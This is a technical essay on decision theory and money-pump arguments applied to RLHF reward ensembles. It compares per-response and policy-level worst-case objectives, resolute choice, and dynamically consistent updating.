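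Hill (2013) makes a related argument in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* that we should judge a person's consistency by the possibilities she planned for, not by a decision tree that a theorist has drawn for her. An investor in a drug company, for example, might expect it to report only whether a trial went badly, to report full results, or to report nothing. By this standard, a network that mishandles an announcement unlike any in its training is not inconsistent, because it had no plan for that case, but its owner still loses money.

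The bound also compares the policy only with others that the network can represent. Sometimes the best plan requires different answers to the same offer, depending on what came before, and a network that receives only the current offer can't follow such a plan, however long it trains. Losing money must also lower the score from every reward model in the ensemble. If one model's score doesn't depend on money and is the lowest in the ensemble, a policy can lose money in every state without lowering the minimum score that the optimiser maximises.

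Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, and this weakens the bound. Let $D(\pi)$ measure how far $\pi$ has moved and $\beta$ be the weight of the penalty, so that the optimiser maximises $J(\pi) - \beta D(\pi)$. The same steps then give

$$d \le e + \beta\,[D(\pi') - D(\pi)].$$

A trained policy can still accept a sure loss if avoiding it would take the policy further from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy buys the ticket 99% of the time and then sells it back 99% of the time. Suppose also that training penalises Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference, the usual measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. At a penalty of $1 per unit, the best policy almost never sells a ticket it has bought. At $10 per unit, the best policy buys the ticket and sells it back about 74% of the time, even with perfect optimisation.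 Coste and colleagues found that worst-case ensembles needed a much smaller penalty than a single reward model, which leaves less room for losses of this kind.

### A single weighting of the models

In its training environment, a policy that maximises a minimum can behave just like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. The lowest of several scores is also the lowest weighted average one can make from them, since the lowest average puts all its weight on the lowest score. The optimiser's problem is therefore to maximise $\min_w \sum_k w_k J_k(\pi)$, where the weights $w_k$ add up to one. If there are finitely many models and policies, and the optimiser may randomise among the policies, von Neumann's minimax theorem allows the two operations to change places:

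$$\max_\pi \min_w \sum_k w_k J_k(\pi) \;=\; \min_w \max_\pi \sum_k w_k J_k(\pi).$$

The optimal policy therefore also maximises the weighted average $\sum_k w^*_k J_k(\pi)$ for some fixed weighting $w^*$. Grünwald and Halpern prove a version of this for an agent that makes one observation and then acts. In that setting, the decision rule with the best worst case is also the best rule against one particular mixture of the distributions in the set. An agent with a single mixture updates by Bayes' rule, and after each observation it still prefers what it planned beforehand.

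Equal weights on the two models of the drug trial, $q = 0.2$ and $q = 0.8$, support holding the ticket. The chance of heads is then one half after either announcement, so the ticket is still worth $50 and turning down $21 is the ordinary choice. Any other weighting that gives each model at least 2% also supports holding.

But the weighting depends on the environment. Suppose the trader offers a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the drug passes. If this is the only offer in training, the optimal policy declines it because the ticket might be worth only $20, and the weighting that justifies declining puts all the weight on $q = 0.2$. If the only offer is instead a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the drug fails, the optimal policy also declines, but the weighting that justifies this puts all the weight on $q = 0.8$. No single $q$ justifies both refusals, because for any $q$ at least one of the tickets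 is worth $50 or more.

If training instead includes both offers, and a fair coin decides which one the agent receives, the optimal policy buys whichever ticket comes up and gains $20 on average for every $q$, because the two tickets hedge each other. This policy shows no ambiguity aversion towards either ticket, although the objective and the models are the same as before. A trader who knows only that a developer used a pessimistic objective therefore can't tell which preferences the policy will display, and Elga and Gustafsson's pumps start from particular preferences. The result also doesn't cover a policy that moves from one of these environments to another, since the weighting that justified its choices in the first may justify none of its choices in the second.

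### Gustafsson's objections to resolute choice

A trained policy that holds the ticket behaves resolutely. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson argues that resolute choice is no answer to a money pump, and he describes six ways of being resolute and objects to each. Most of these objections concern what a reasoning agent can justify to itself, so they may not apply to a system that doesn't deliberate.

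The most direct way to be resolute is to follow the plan while preferring not to. Gustafsson calls this irrational, and the Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar objection. The plan may have served the agent's ends when it was adopted, but once the agent prefers $21 to the ticket, keeping the ticket no longer serves them. This objection applies only if the agent has a preference when it chooses. A network that maps histories to actions may not have one, and if we infer its preferences from its behaviour, it prefers the ticket. Even if refusing to sell is irrational, the trader still doesn't get the ticket.

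An agent might instead care about sticking to its plans. It could have a second-order preference for steadfastness, or it could count "keeping the ticket as planned" as a better outcome than merely keeping the ticket. Gustafsson answers that such a second-order preference belongs in the agent's overall preferences with everything else it cares about. On the second version, it is unclear why the agent would care, at the later choice, about a plan it no longer has reason to follow. Wanting not to have been pumped, for its own sake, resembles honouring a sunk cost.

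Bradley and Stefánsson are more sympathetic to agents whose choices depend on what might have happened. They argue that a chance of something good can be valuable in itself, so that a 50% chance of a prize can be worth more than half as much as the prize, and that such values can justify violating Consequentialism. Both sides are discussing what it is reasonable to want, but a network can respond to its history without wanting anything.

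The remaining two proposals for how an agent sticks to a plan against temptation are closer to what training does. In the first, adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences so that it prefers to carry the plan out. In the second, adopting a plan removes the agent's ability to deviate. Gustafsson finds the second hard to believe of people, who can usually still deviate from their plans. He also objects that both proposals change the decision problem. If the agent can rewrite its preferences or bind itself, the decision tree should include that option, and one can set its cost high enough that the agent declines it. And if an agent has to replace its preferences to escape exploitation, that implies something was wrong with them.

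These objections seem right to me only against a defence of the original preferences, which a developer doesn't need to defend. Training is an extra step outside the trader's game, but the developer took it before the trader arrived, so the trader can't charge for it. A developer can also concede that recomputing the worst case after every observation is a bad way to run a purchasing agent. Elga and Gustafsson's proof is still valid on this view, but it doesn't cover the trained policy. It would cover a deployed system that works out its preferences afresh at each offer.

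### Remembering what one has turned down

Under Gustafsson's sixth, weaker version of resoluteness, an agent follows its plan unless it positively prefers to deviate. An agent that strictly prefers $21 to its ticket can therefore still sell. This version can help agents with incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked.

Suppose the purchasing agent can't rank $41 of credit against a crate of spare parts, and adding or removing a dollar doesn't change that. It swaps the credit for the crate, then swaps the crate for $40 of credit. Neither trade goes against a preference, but the agent has lost a dollar for nothing.

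The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a rule that prevents this: never choose an option that you rank below one you previously turned down. The agent has given up $41, so it refuses $40 and keeps the crate. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it has no preference between the crate and $40. Thornley argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent knows which offers are coming and can predict its own choices. The rule could do so only if everything the agent could get from a later choice were worse than something it had already turned down, and an agent with foresight wouldn't have put itself in that position.

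Gustafsson's complaint about the sixth version applies here too. If the agent doesn't prefer the crate to $40, it may not be irrational to take the $40. But a designer who wants a system that can't be pumped needs only a rule that the system can follow, and to follow this one, the system only has to remember past offers.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* formalizes the idea as a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, the agent lists the plans that are acceptable now, removes any that another plan on the list strictly beat at an earlier point, and picks any of the rest. Petersen proves that naive agents using the rule avoid dominated plans, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent intends to do afterwards. Sophisticated agents avoid them even without that condition. The essay omits the proofs for resolute agents, because an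 agent that carries out its original plan never carries out one that looked worse at the start. It notes that people working on AI alignment often discuss an informal version of resolute choice as "updatelessness".

Petersen wrote the essay to defend Thornley's proposal for building AI agents that willingly shut down when someone presses a button. The proposal relies on incomplete preferences, and John Wentworth and David Lorell had objected that such preferences lead agents into dominated strategies. Another worry is that the rule might gradually complete the agent's preferences, removing the gaps that the proposal needs. Petersen argues that this doesn't happen when the agent knows the structure of its choices, and proves limits on how far this process can go when the agent doesn't.

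These rules apply to the coin ticket if the agent prefers one option to another only when every probability in its set agrees. The agent buys the ticket for $49, since the ticket is worth $50 for every $q$. After a match, the ticket could be worth anything from $20 to $80, so the agent has no preference between the ticket and $21. It has already turned down $49, so under Thornley's rule it refuses the $21. A maxmin agent could follow the same rule and keep its ticket, but it would be choosing against its strict preference for the $21, so Gustafsson's first objection would apply again.

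### Updating in a way that preserves the plan

A system that recalculates after deployment can also keep to its plan if it changes how it updates, for instance by discarding the distributions that would make it deviate. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) illustrates this with an urn of 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow. The agent puts the chance of drawing red anywhere between 1/4 and 5/12. It learns whether the drawn ball is yellow and, if it isn't, bets on black or red for a prize of, say, $36.

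If a yellow ball pays nothing, the agent's best plan is to bet on black, which has a worst-case value of $12 against $9 for red. If a yellow ball also pays $36, the best plan is to bet on red, which has a worst-case value of $24 against $21 for black. The agent then learns that the ball isn't yellow and updates every distribution in its set. The chance of black now lies between 4/9 and 4/7, so the worst-case value is $16 for a bet on black and about $15.43 for a bet on red. The agent therefore bets on black in both problems and abandons its plan in the second.

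To preserve its plans, the agent keeps only the distributions that make black at least as likely as red in the first problem, and only those that make red at least as likely as black in the second. Each time, the planned bet remains the best one. A single update to equal odds would preserve both plans, but it fails if the agent can also take a certain $19 once it knows that the ball isn't yellow. Its original plans don't change, but preserving the first now requires a chance of black of at least 19/36, and preserving the second requires at most 17/36. No single update can do both, so the update must depend on the prizes, a dependence that troubled Siniscalchi.

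The ticket case needs only a tiny correction. If the agent discards values of $q$ below 0.21 after a match, it will turn down $21. Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011) give algorithms for such updating in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* and describe them as easy to implement. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends the approach to several other theories of ambiguity aversion.

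Infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose models can't include an exact description of the world, uses a different method to keep an agent to its plan. When an observation rules out some branches of the future, the agent still counts the value it expected from them. It does this by adding that value, for each distribution in its set, to a running total called an offset.

Suppose the ticket-holder plans to hold after either announcement, and the referee announces a match. For each $q$, the mismatch branch would have contributed $50(1-q)$ dollars, which goes into the offset. Holding is now worth $50q + 50(1-q) = 50$ dollars for every $q$. Selling is worth $10.50 + 50(1-q)$ dollars, which can be as low as $20.50. The agent makes the same comparison it made at the start, and holds. The full rule then rescales these values without changing their order.

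The offset depends on what the agent would have done on the other branch. If it would have sold after a mismatch, the offset is $10.50. With that offset, selling after a match scores $21 and holding scores $20.50. The update therefore preserves bad plans as well as good ones, so the agent still has to choose the right plan at the start.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this type, described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agent had lower worst-case regret (shortfall from the best policy's reward) than classical agents in an environment with unknown odds. It also chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to the choice it expects the agent to make. Aryal and colleagues show that the update can run on a computer, but the agent handles only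 problems in which the state doesn't change, so they don't test it against a trader who makes a series of offers.

Some theorists would rather accept the reversals. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) argues that a reversal can be a reasonable downside of learning, because new information may help the agent judge which of its probability distributions to trust. But this defence doesn't help the agent that sells its ticket. Every value of $q$ gives a match the same probability, one half, so the announcement provides no evidence about which $q$ is right.

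### When re-optimising is right

Keeping to the plan is sometimes a mistake, depending on when the bookie in Grünwald and Halpern's games picks the distribution. If the bookie picks it before the observation, the agent's best strategy is the plan with the best worst case at the outset, but if the bookie picks it afterwards, the agent does best to work out the worst case again.

In their example, an agent predicts whether a variable is 0 or 1. It knows that the chance of 1 is two thirds, and before predicting it sees a signal whose connection with the variable is completely unknown. If the bookie chose before the signal, the agent should ignore the signal and predict 1, which makes it wrong a third of the time. If the bookie chooses after the signal, the chance of 1 could be anything, and the agent does best to predict by tossing a fair coin. Each strategy is consistent within its own game.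 The apparent inconsistency comes from planning for one bookie and then acting as if facing the other.

Suppose that, in the original circuit-board trade, a dishonest warehouse worker can tamper with lot A after the laboratory's announcement and cut its chance of working to 20%. An agent that swapped $41 of credit for the crate and keeps it then has something worth $20. An agent that recalculates and sells the crate for $40 loses only $1, although refusing the first swap would have been better. A policy trained on the assumption that $q$ is unknown but fixed would buy and hold, so it would do worse than the recalculating agent it was supposed to improve on.

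Most ensembles seem closer to the first game. A developer fixes the reward models before deployment, and nobody chooses a new one after reading each message. The same is true of a world model when the uncertainty is about a fixed fact, such as how reliable a supplier is. It is not true when an opponent can change the facts in response to what the agent learns, and a developer who expects such an opponent should train the policy against one.

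Grünwald and Halpern show that the two games also have the same solution when every distribution allows every observation and the set is rectangular, meaning that any distribution's predictions after one observation can be combined with any other's after a different observation. Making the ticket-holder's set rectangular requires adding the possibility that heads has a 20% chance after both a match and a mismatch. The ticket's worst-case value is then $20 from the beginning. The agent never pays $49 for it, so the trader has nothing to buy back, but the agent also gives up a bet that is worth $50 for every fixed value of $q$.

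## The case that most ensemble objectives never create the inconsistency

A policy only needs to be resolute if its objective would lead a re-optimising agent to abandon the plan. Many ensemble objectives for language models would not, because they combine the reward models' scores into one number for each response before averaging over responses. An agent that maximises the average of that number is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, however pessimistically the scores are combined.

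Let $r_k(y)$ be the score that reward model $k$ gives outcome $y$. A per-outcome minimum takes the lowest score for each outcome and then averages over outcomes. A policy-level minimum averages first:

$$\text{per-outcome: } \mathbb{E}\big[\min_k r_k(y)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{policy-level: } \min_k \mathbb{E}\big[r_k(y)\big].$$

The policy-level value is always at least as high as the other value. It is strictly higher when a policy's good results under one model offset its bad results under another, and a trader can exploit this hedging.

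### A lottery between two reward models

Suppose outcome A scores 1 on one reward model and 0 on another, while outcome B scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. A fair lottery between them averages 0.5 on each model.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Policy-level minimum | Per-outcome minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair lottery | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses the same scores to show that the best policy may have to randomise. If a policy chooses A with probability $x$, its policy-level minimum is $\min(x, 1-x)$, which is highest when $x$ is one half.

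Now suppose a trader offers the lottery for 0.49, and payments count equally in both reward models. An agent that re-optimises under the policy-level minimum buys it, because 0.5 is more than 0.49. Once the lottery is drawn, the outcome has a lowest score of 0, so the agent sells it back for 0.01. Whichever outcome it drew, the agent has lost 0.48 under both reward models. A fixed policy trained on the same objective would buy the lottery and keep the result, just as it would keep the coin ticket.

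Under the per-outcome minimum, the lottery is worth 0 before the draw and its result is worth 0 afterwards, so the agent never pays 0.49. If it already owned the lottery, it would accept 0.01 for it at either time, so the draw doesn't change its preference.

All the odds in this example are known. The coin is fair, and everyone sees how it lands. The policy-level agent values the toss only before it happens, then wants another. A trader can therefore charge the agent 0.49 each time to exchange the drawn outcome for a new lottery. After three exchanges, the agent is worse off under both models than if it had kept its first draw.

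Hedging can also work across situations. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, a fair coin decides which of two situations the agent faces, and the rewards depend on an unknown number $t$ between 0 and 1. In the first situation, the best action gives a reward of $1-t$. In the second, a safe action gives 0 and a risky one gives $2t-1$, which is highest when the first situation's reward is lowest. The best plan takes the risky action half the time and guarantees an average reward of 0.25, whereas always taking the safe action guarantees only 0. But an agent that re-optimises after reaching the second situation considers only the rewards there, and it plays safe because the risky action could give −1. For a language model, the two situations might be two users' prompts.

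### Why a per-outcome minimum survives re-optimising

Write $m(y)$ for the lowest score of outcome $y$. If the agent will learn whether some event $E$ has happened, its objective splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[m] = P(E)\,\mathbb{E}[m \mid E] + P(\text{not-}E)\,\mathbb{E}[m \mid \text{not-}E].$$

What the agent does after $E$ affects only the first part, so the best overall plan already contains the best continuation after $E$. An agent that recalculates after $E$ therefore finds the same continuation. The policy-level minimum doesn't split this way, because the agent must score both parts with the same model $k$ when it plans, but can use a different $k$ after each announcement if it re-optimises.

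The drift penalty complicates this slightly, since it depends on the policy's probabilities and not only on the outcome. It doesn't bring the reversal back. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{m(y)/\beta},$$

a standard result that Hahami and colleagues also use. Suppose the model has written half a response and then re-optimises. It reweights the remaining continuations by the same factors as before, so their relative probabilities stay the same. A reference policy with bad trading habits can still pass some of them on, but that loss doesn't come from pessimism.

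The average still needs a set of probabilities, which the training episodes supply. A per-outcome minimum over reward models makes an agent pessimistic about what people want, not about facts such as whether a drug will pass its trial. If every reward model assigns $100 a value of $100, taking the minimum doesn't change the value of the coin ticket. The agent values the ticket using whatever odds it met in training, so it lacks the pair of ambiguity-averse preferences that Elga and Gustafsson's proof requires.

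Its pessimism still has a cost. The per-outcome agent won't pay even 0.01 for the lottery, although both reward models value it at 0.5.

### Penalties for disagreement

Taking the lowest score is only one way to be pessimistic. Coste and colleagues also tested uncertainty-weighted optimisation, which takes the ensemble's average score for a response and subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$R_{\text{UWO}}(q,a) = \text{mean}_i\, R_i(q,a) - \lambda\, \text{variance}_i\, R_i(q,a).$$

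This objective also assigns one number to each response. Outcome A has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it is worth 0.375 with $\lambda = 0.5$, the setting that worked best when picking among candidate responses. B is worth the same, and a lottery between them is worth 0.375 both before and after the draw.

The order of operations matters here too. If a developer applied the penalty to the policy's average scores, the lottery would have no variance, because both models give it 0.5. A re-optimising agent would buy it for 0.49 and then sell the drawn outcome for 0.38. The inconsistency can therefore appear whenever an objective averages over outcomes and then combines the models by a rule that rewards hedging, even if that rule isn't a minimum.

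The formula that Hahami and colleagues use to move between the mean and the minimum also covers the disagreement penalty. Their derivation starts with a distribution $p$ of possible rewards for one response to one prompt. An adversary may replace $p$ with a harsher distribution $Q$, but pays a cost for moving away from it:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) \Big\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

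The adversary does best by multiplying the probability of each reward $r$ by $e^{-r/\beta}$ and rescaling, which shifts weight towards low rewards. If $p$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula becomes exactly $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the uncertainty-weighted rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

For other distributions, that rule keeps only the first two terms of a longer series. With $\beta = 1$, the full formula gives outcome A a value of 0.380, and the shortened one gives 0.375. With $\beta = 0.1$, the values are 0.07 and −0.75, and the second is lower than either model's score. Hahami and colleagues note this excess pessimism at small $\beta$ but still recommend the shortened version by default, because small ensembles give poor estimates of the later terms. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

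These formulas don't make preferences reverse, because the adversary acts separately on each response. Each formula, exact or approximate, therefore gives each response a single reward. A badly estimated penalty makes that reward wrong, but an agent can still maximise a wrong reward consistently.

### Published methods, sorted by formula

The worst-case rule of Coste and colleagues scores each response separately, so it reduced overoptimisation without creating dynamic inconsistency. When used to pick the best of many candidate responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, ensembles improved the final score from the large "gold" reward model by about 30% over single reward models, and by about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. The gains persisted as the reward models grew from 7 million parameters to 1.3 billion, so ensembles added a benefit that larger reward models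 didn't provide.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* reaches a per-response minimum differently, using a method called PEPO that trains several policies on separate parts of the preference data. Each policy implies a reward for every response, which is higher the more training has raised that response's probability. PEPO takes the lowest implied reward for each response and generates text from the policy that this reward would produce. To do so exactly, it draws a complete response from one member of the ensemble, then accepts or rejects it at random, with a lower chance of acceptance if another member gives the response a much lower probability. PEPO did better than ordinary direct preference optimisation on language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and also performed well at 34 billion.

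In contrast, *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, by Zhang, Ton and colleagues, does take a minimum at the level of the whole policy. Its reward model converts each response into a list of numbers, $e(y)$, and scores it by a weighted sum of them, where the weights are uncertain. The paper's method, AdvPO, looks for the weights within a confidence region that give the policy its lowest average score, and trains the policy against them. It also subtracts the average score that the same weights give some reference responses, which keeps the method from becoming too cautious.

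Without the reference responses, AdvPO's penalty is proportional to the length of the policy's average list, $\|\mathbb{E}[e(y)]\|$, with length measured so that unfamiliar directions count for more. Penalising each response separately would use the average length, $\mathbb{E}\|e(y)\|$. AdvPO's penalty is never the larger of the two, because opposite entries cancel when the lists are averaged. Zhang and colleagues prove that their full objective is less pessimistic than per-response penalties, and report better results than those methods on dialogue and summarisation. This cancelling is the same hedging that made the lottery attractive. A fixed policy keeps it, but an agent that recalculated the worst weights for each response would lose it.

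The distinction is easy to blur in practice. The objective that Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, write down mixes the average score from one trusted reward model, $\hat r$, with a policy-level minimum:

$$J_\lambda = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\hat r] + (1-\lambda)\min_k \mathbb{E}[r_k].$$

Mixing in a trusted model reduces the reversal but doesn't remove it. If model 1 is the trusted one and $\lambda = 0.4$, the lottery is still worth 0.5, A is worth 0.4 and B is worth 0. A trader can make a certain 0.08 from a re-optimising agent by selling it the lottery for 0.49 and then buying back whichever outcome occurs for 0.41.

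Yet the experiments appear to use the lowest score for each response. In one test, Yan and colleagues replaced the five reward scores with random draws from the same normal distribution. They attribute the method's stability to the minimum narrowing the range of rewards. Taking the lowest of five draws for each response cuts the variance by more than half, whereas a policy-level minimum would use all the scores from one reward model and leave the variance unchanged.

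The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model, trained for 800 steps and tested on 16 benchmarks. With $\lambda = 0.4$, average accuracy was 2.42% higher than under standard training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, standard training lowered accuracy from 33.2% to 31.5%, while the mixed objective raised it to 36.2%. The two methods differed by less than one percentage point on nine of the benchmarks, though. These results support pessimism about rewards, but probably not the policy-level formula in the paper.

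The policy-level formula can also be used for fairness between groups of users, rather than for uncertainty. A developer may fit a separate reward model to each group, then maximise the average score of the worst-served group. If A suits one group and B suits the other, an even lottery between them gives each group an average of 0.5, which many people would call fair. Once the lottery has been drawn, one group has nothing, and a system that re-optimises for the worst-served group would choose to draw again. Taking the minimum across groups for each response would avoid this, but it would also rate the lottery no better than always favouring the same group.

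The table leaves out drift penalties and the reference responses in AdvPO.

| Method | Quantity maximised | Where the models are combined |
|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues, worst case | $\mathbb{E}[\min_k r_k]$ | Each response |
| Coste and colleagues, uncertainty-weighted | $\mathbb{E}[\text{mean} - \lambda\,\text{variance}]$ | Each response |
| Hahami and colleagues | $\mathbb{E}[\tilde r]$ | Each response |
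| PEPO | $\mathbb{E}[\text{lowest implied reward}]$ | Each response |
| Yan and colleagues, as written | $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\hat r] + (1-\lambda)\min_k \mathbb{E}[r_k]$ | Whole policy |
| Yan and colleagues, apparently as run | $\mathbb{E}[\lambda \hat r + (1-\lambda)\min_k r_k]$ | Each response |
| AdvPO | $\min_w \mathbb{E}[r_w]$, over weights $w$ | Whole policy |
| Worst-served user group | $\min_g \mathbb{E}[r_g]$, over groups $g$ | Whole policy |

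### Single turns and whole conversations

When a system answers one question and stops, its response is the whole outcome. In a longer exchange, a developer can take the minimum once for the whole conversation or once for each turn, and the results differ. Suppose the agent produces A in the first turn and B in the second. The conversation's total reward is 1 under each reward model, so the minimum total is 1. But the minimum at each turn is 0, so adding the minimums gives 0.

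Taking the minimum of the models' total scores for each whole conversation creates no inconsistency, because it is a per-outcome minimum with the conversation as the outcome. But the agent has to remember the scores so far. After A, producing B raises the lowest total from 0 to 1. If the agent resets its totals at each turn, B's minimum is 0, so the agent will prefer a bland response that scores 0.1 on both models. It then abandons its plan to produce B and finishes with a lowest total of 0.1 instead of 1.

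Adding up per-turn minima needs no memory and never produces a reversal, but it can undervalue combinations. An agent that owned both A and B, and priced each by its own lowest score, would sell them for 0.01 apiece. Under either reward model, it would have exchanged a pair worth 1 for 0.02. The trader could do this only once, because the agent wouldn't pay to get A and B back.

PEPO involves a similar choice within a single response. It has an exact method and a faster one that approximates the calculation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose one model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Both models give the pair a probability of 0.16, but multiplying the lowest probability at each token gives 0.04. Rescaling at each token changes these figures but doesn't generally make the two methods agree.

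A more serious problem arises when a response is a gamble. Suppose two reward models score trading decisions by expected payoff, one using a 20% chance that the drug passes its trial and the other using 80%. Before the referee's announcement, buying the coin ticket for $49 scores +1 on both models. After either announcement, selling scores 21 on both, while holding scores 20 on one and 80 on the other. A policy that learns to maximise the lowest score for each decision separately will buy the ticket and then sell it back for $21, losing $28.

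The formula still takes the minimum inside the average, but each reward model's score is already an average over the ways the coin and the trial might turn out. The protection therefore holds only when the models score finished outcomes, such as the money the agent ends up with. Most chatbot answers are close to finished outcomes, but a trading decision isn't unless the developer waits to see how the trade turned out before scoring it.

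### Worst cases at every step

Reinforcement learning usually calculates a situation's value from the values of the situations that can follow it. A nested minimum takes a new worst case at each stage of this calculation. A and B each have a worst score of 0, so working backwards from them gives the lottery a value of 0.

*Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this. If the possible rewards in different situations are linked, a nested minimum gives the correct worst case for a larger problem in which they are independent. For the lottery, the two original reward models give A and B scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The larger problem adds (1, 1) and (0, 0), and under (0, 0) the lottery is worth 0. The larger set is rectangular because the worst case for each situation can be picked independently.

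Developers accept the extra pessimism largely because rectangular sets make computation easier. Grand-Clément shows that when the uncertainty concerns how the world responds to actions, finding the worst case for even one fixed policy can be computationally intractable. Rectangular sets avoid this by letting an algorithm work backwards one step at a time. He also proves that this method gives the right answer for every choice of rewards and starting point only if the set is rectangular once all mixtures of its members are included. Gadot and colleagues object that rectangular sets have no practical justification and could make a self-driving car too cautious to approach its destination.

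The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider had proved a related result about preferences. A maxmin agent that updates every distribution in its set is dynamically consistent if and only if the set is rectangular, according to Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*. To make a set rectangular for announcements $E_1, \dots, E_n$, one adds every distribution of the form

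$$\sum_i P_0(E_i)\, P_i(\,\cdot \mid E_i),$$

where $P_0, P_1, \dots, P_n$ can be any members of the original set. One member supplies the odds of the announcements, and a different member may supply the odds after each.

For the coin ticket, let the chance of heads be $q_1$ after a match and $1 - q_2$ after a mismatch. Before the announcement it is

$$\tfrac12 q_1 + \tfrac12 (1-q_2),$$

which can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, since $q_1$ and $q_2$ no longer have to be equal. This is why a rectangular set makes the ticket worth $20 from the start, so that nothing reverses. A ticket on tails is worth $20 too, and so are tickets on the drug passing or failing its trial. The agent no longer prefers the coin to the drug trial, which removes the preferences that Elga and Gustafsson's proof starts from. But it now treats a coin that it knows to be fair as though its odds were unknown.

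This can lead to strange choices even without a trader. Bastianello and colleagues return to Ellsberg's three-colour urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green. The agent will hear whether the drawn ball is green before it learns the exact colour. In the rectangular set, the chance of red can be as low as one ninth, and the chance of "blue or green" can be zero. If the prize is $100, the agent values a bet on red at $11 and a bet on "blue or green" at nothing. It therefore prefers to bet on red, even though it knows that bet is half as likely to win.

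The figure of one ninth comes from multiplying two probabilities that require different urns. The chance that the ball isn't green is one third if all 60 uncertain balls are green. Once we know the ball isn't green, the chance that it's red is one third if all 60 are blue. Bastianello and colleagues accept the reversed ranking because they think it reflects the ambiguity that the announcement adds. But if a developer's urn or supplier is fixed, training guards against a situation that can't occur.

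### When the fee for silence returns

The set depends on which announcements the agent expects, so it can change with the schedule. If the referee will stay silent, the original set needs no additions and the ticket is worth $50. If the referee will speak, the enlarged set makes the ticket worth $20, or $21 if the trader has offered that much to buy it. An agent that rebuilds its set for each schedule will pay $28 for silence, because that leaves it with $22, which is more than $21. It never reverses a preference within either schedule, but it still pays $28 to keep a ticket it could have kept for nothing.

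A nested minimum can build this mistake into a trained policy. Suppose a simulator includes the choice between paying for silence and hearing the referee. If the agent pays, the ticket depends on a coin with a known one-half chance of heads, and the calculated value is $22 after the fee. If it doesn't pay, the referee announces a match or a mismatch. The calculation uses a 20% chance of heads in either case, with selling valued at $21 and holding at $20. The optimal policy therefore pays, and the owner loses $28 even if the policy is never re-optimised after deployment.

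The earlier guarantee against sure losses doesn't rule this out, because it came from comparing two policies with the coin and the drug trial held fixed. In the nested calculation, the chance of heads can be 50% if the agent pays and 20% if it doesn't, as though the referee's words could change how the coin lands. If they could, $28 would be a reasonable price for silence.

If the agent uses the enlarged set on both branches, the ticket is worth $20 whether or not the referee speaks, which removes the fee. But the agent must also use that set when no referee is present, so it turns down a ticket on a fair coin at $21. To protect the agent against every announcement a trader might arrange, a developer would have to enlarge the set for each one in advance. Each enlargement can lower the price the agent will pay for a bet but never raise it.

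## The case that training can produce myopic or sophisticated behaviour

A developer can avoid nested minima, train on a policy-level minimum, and still get a policy that sells its ticket. The objective only ranks policies, and which one training produces also depends on the learning algorithm and on what the network can remember. Some algorithms search for the best complete plan. Others improve one decision at a time while taking the rest of the policy as given, and if preferences reverse, these algorithms tend to produce a sophisticated or myopic plan.

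### Three types of policy and a gym membership

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) formally defines resolute, naive and sophisticated policies. It studies how to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour when the agent discounts hyperbolically, as many people seem to. For example, the agent might value a reward $t$ steps away at $1/(1+t)$ of its full value.

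The agent can buy a gym membership, which costs 1, or go home. If it buys, it can then exercise, which costs 16 and brings a benefit of 30 one step later, or go home for nothing. At the start, buying and then exercising is worth

$$-1 - \tfrac{16}{2} + \tfrac{30}{3} = 1,$$

which is better than going home at once (0) or buying and then going home (−1). But after the agent has bought the membership, the effort and the benefit are both one step closer. Exercising is now worth $-16 + \tfrac{30}{2} = -1$, so the agent would rather go home.

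Let $V^\pi_n(h)$ be the discounted reward that policy $\pi$ can expect after history $h$, if discounting began $n$ steps earlier. Let $Q^\pi_0(h,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ now and following $\pi$ afterwards, with discounting that begins now. For a history of $t$ steps, the definitions are:

| Type | Condition after every history $h$ | At the gym | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
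| Resolute | No other policy has a higher $V_t(h)$ | Buys and exercises | 1 |
| Naive | Each action it takes begins some plan that maximises $V_0(h)$ | Buys, then goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Each action it takes maximises $Q^\pi_0(h,a)$ | Goes home at once | 0 |

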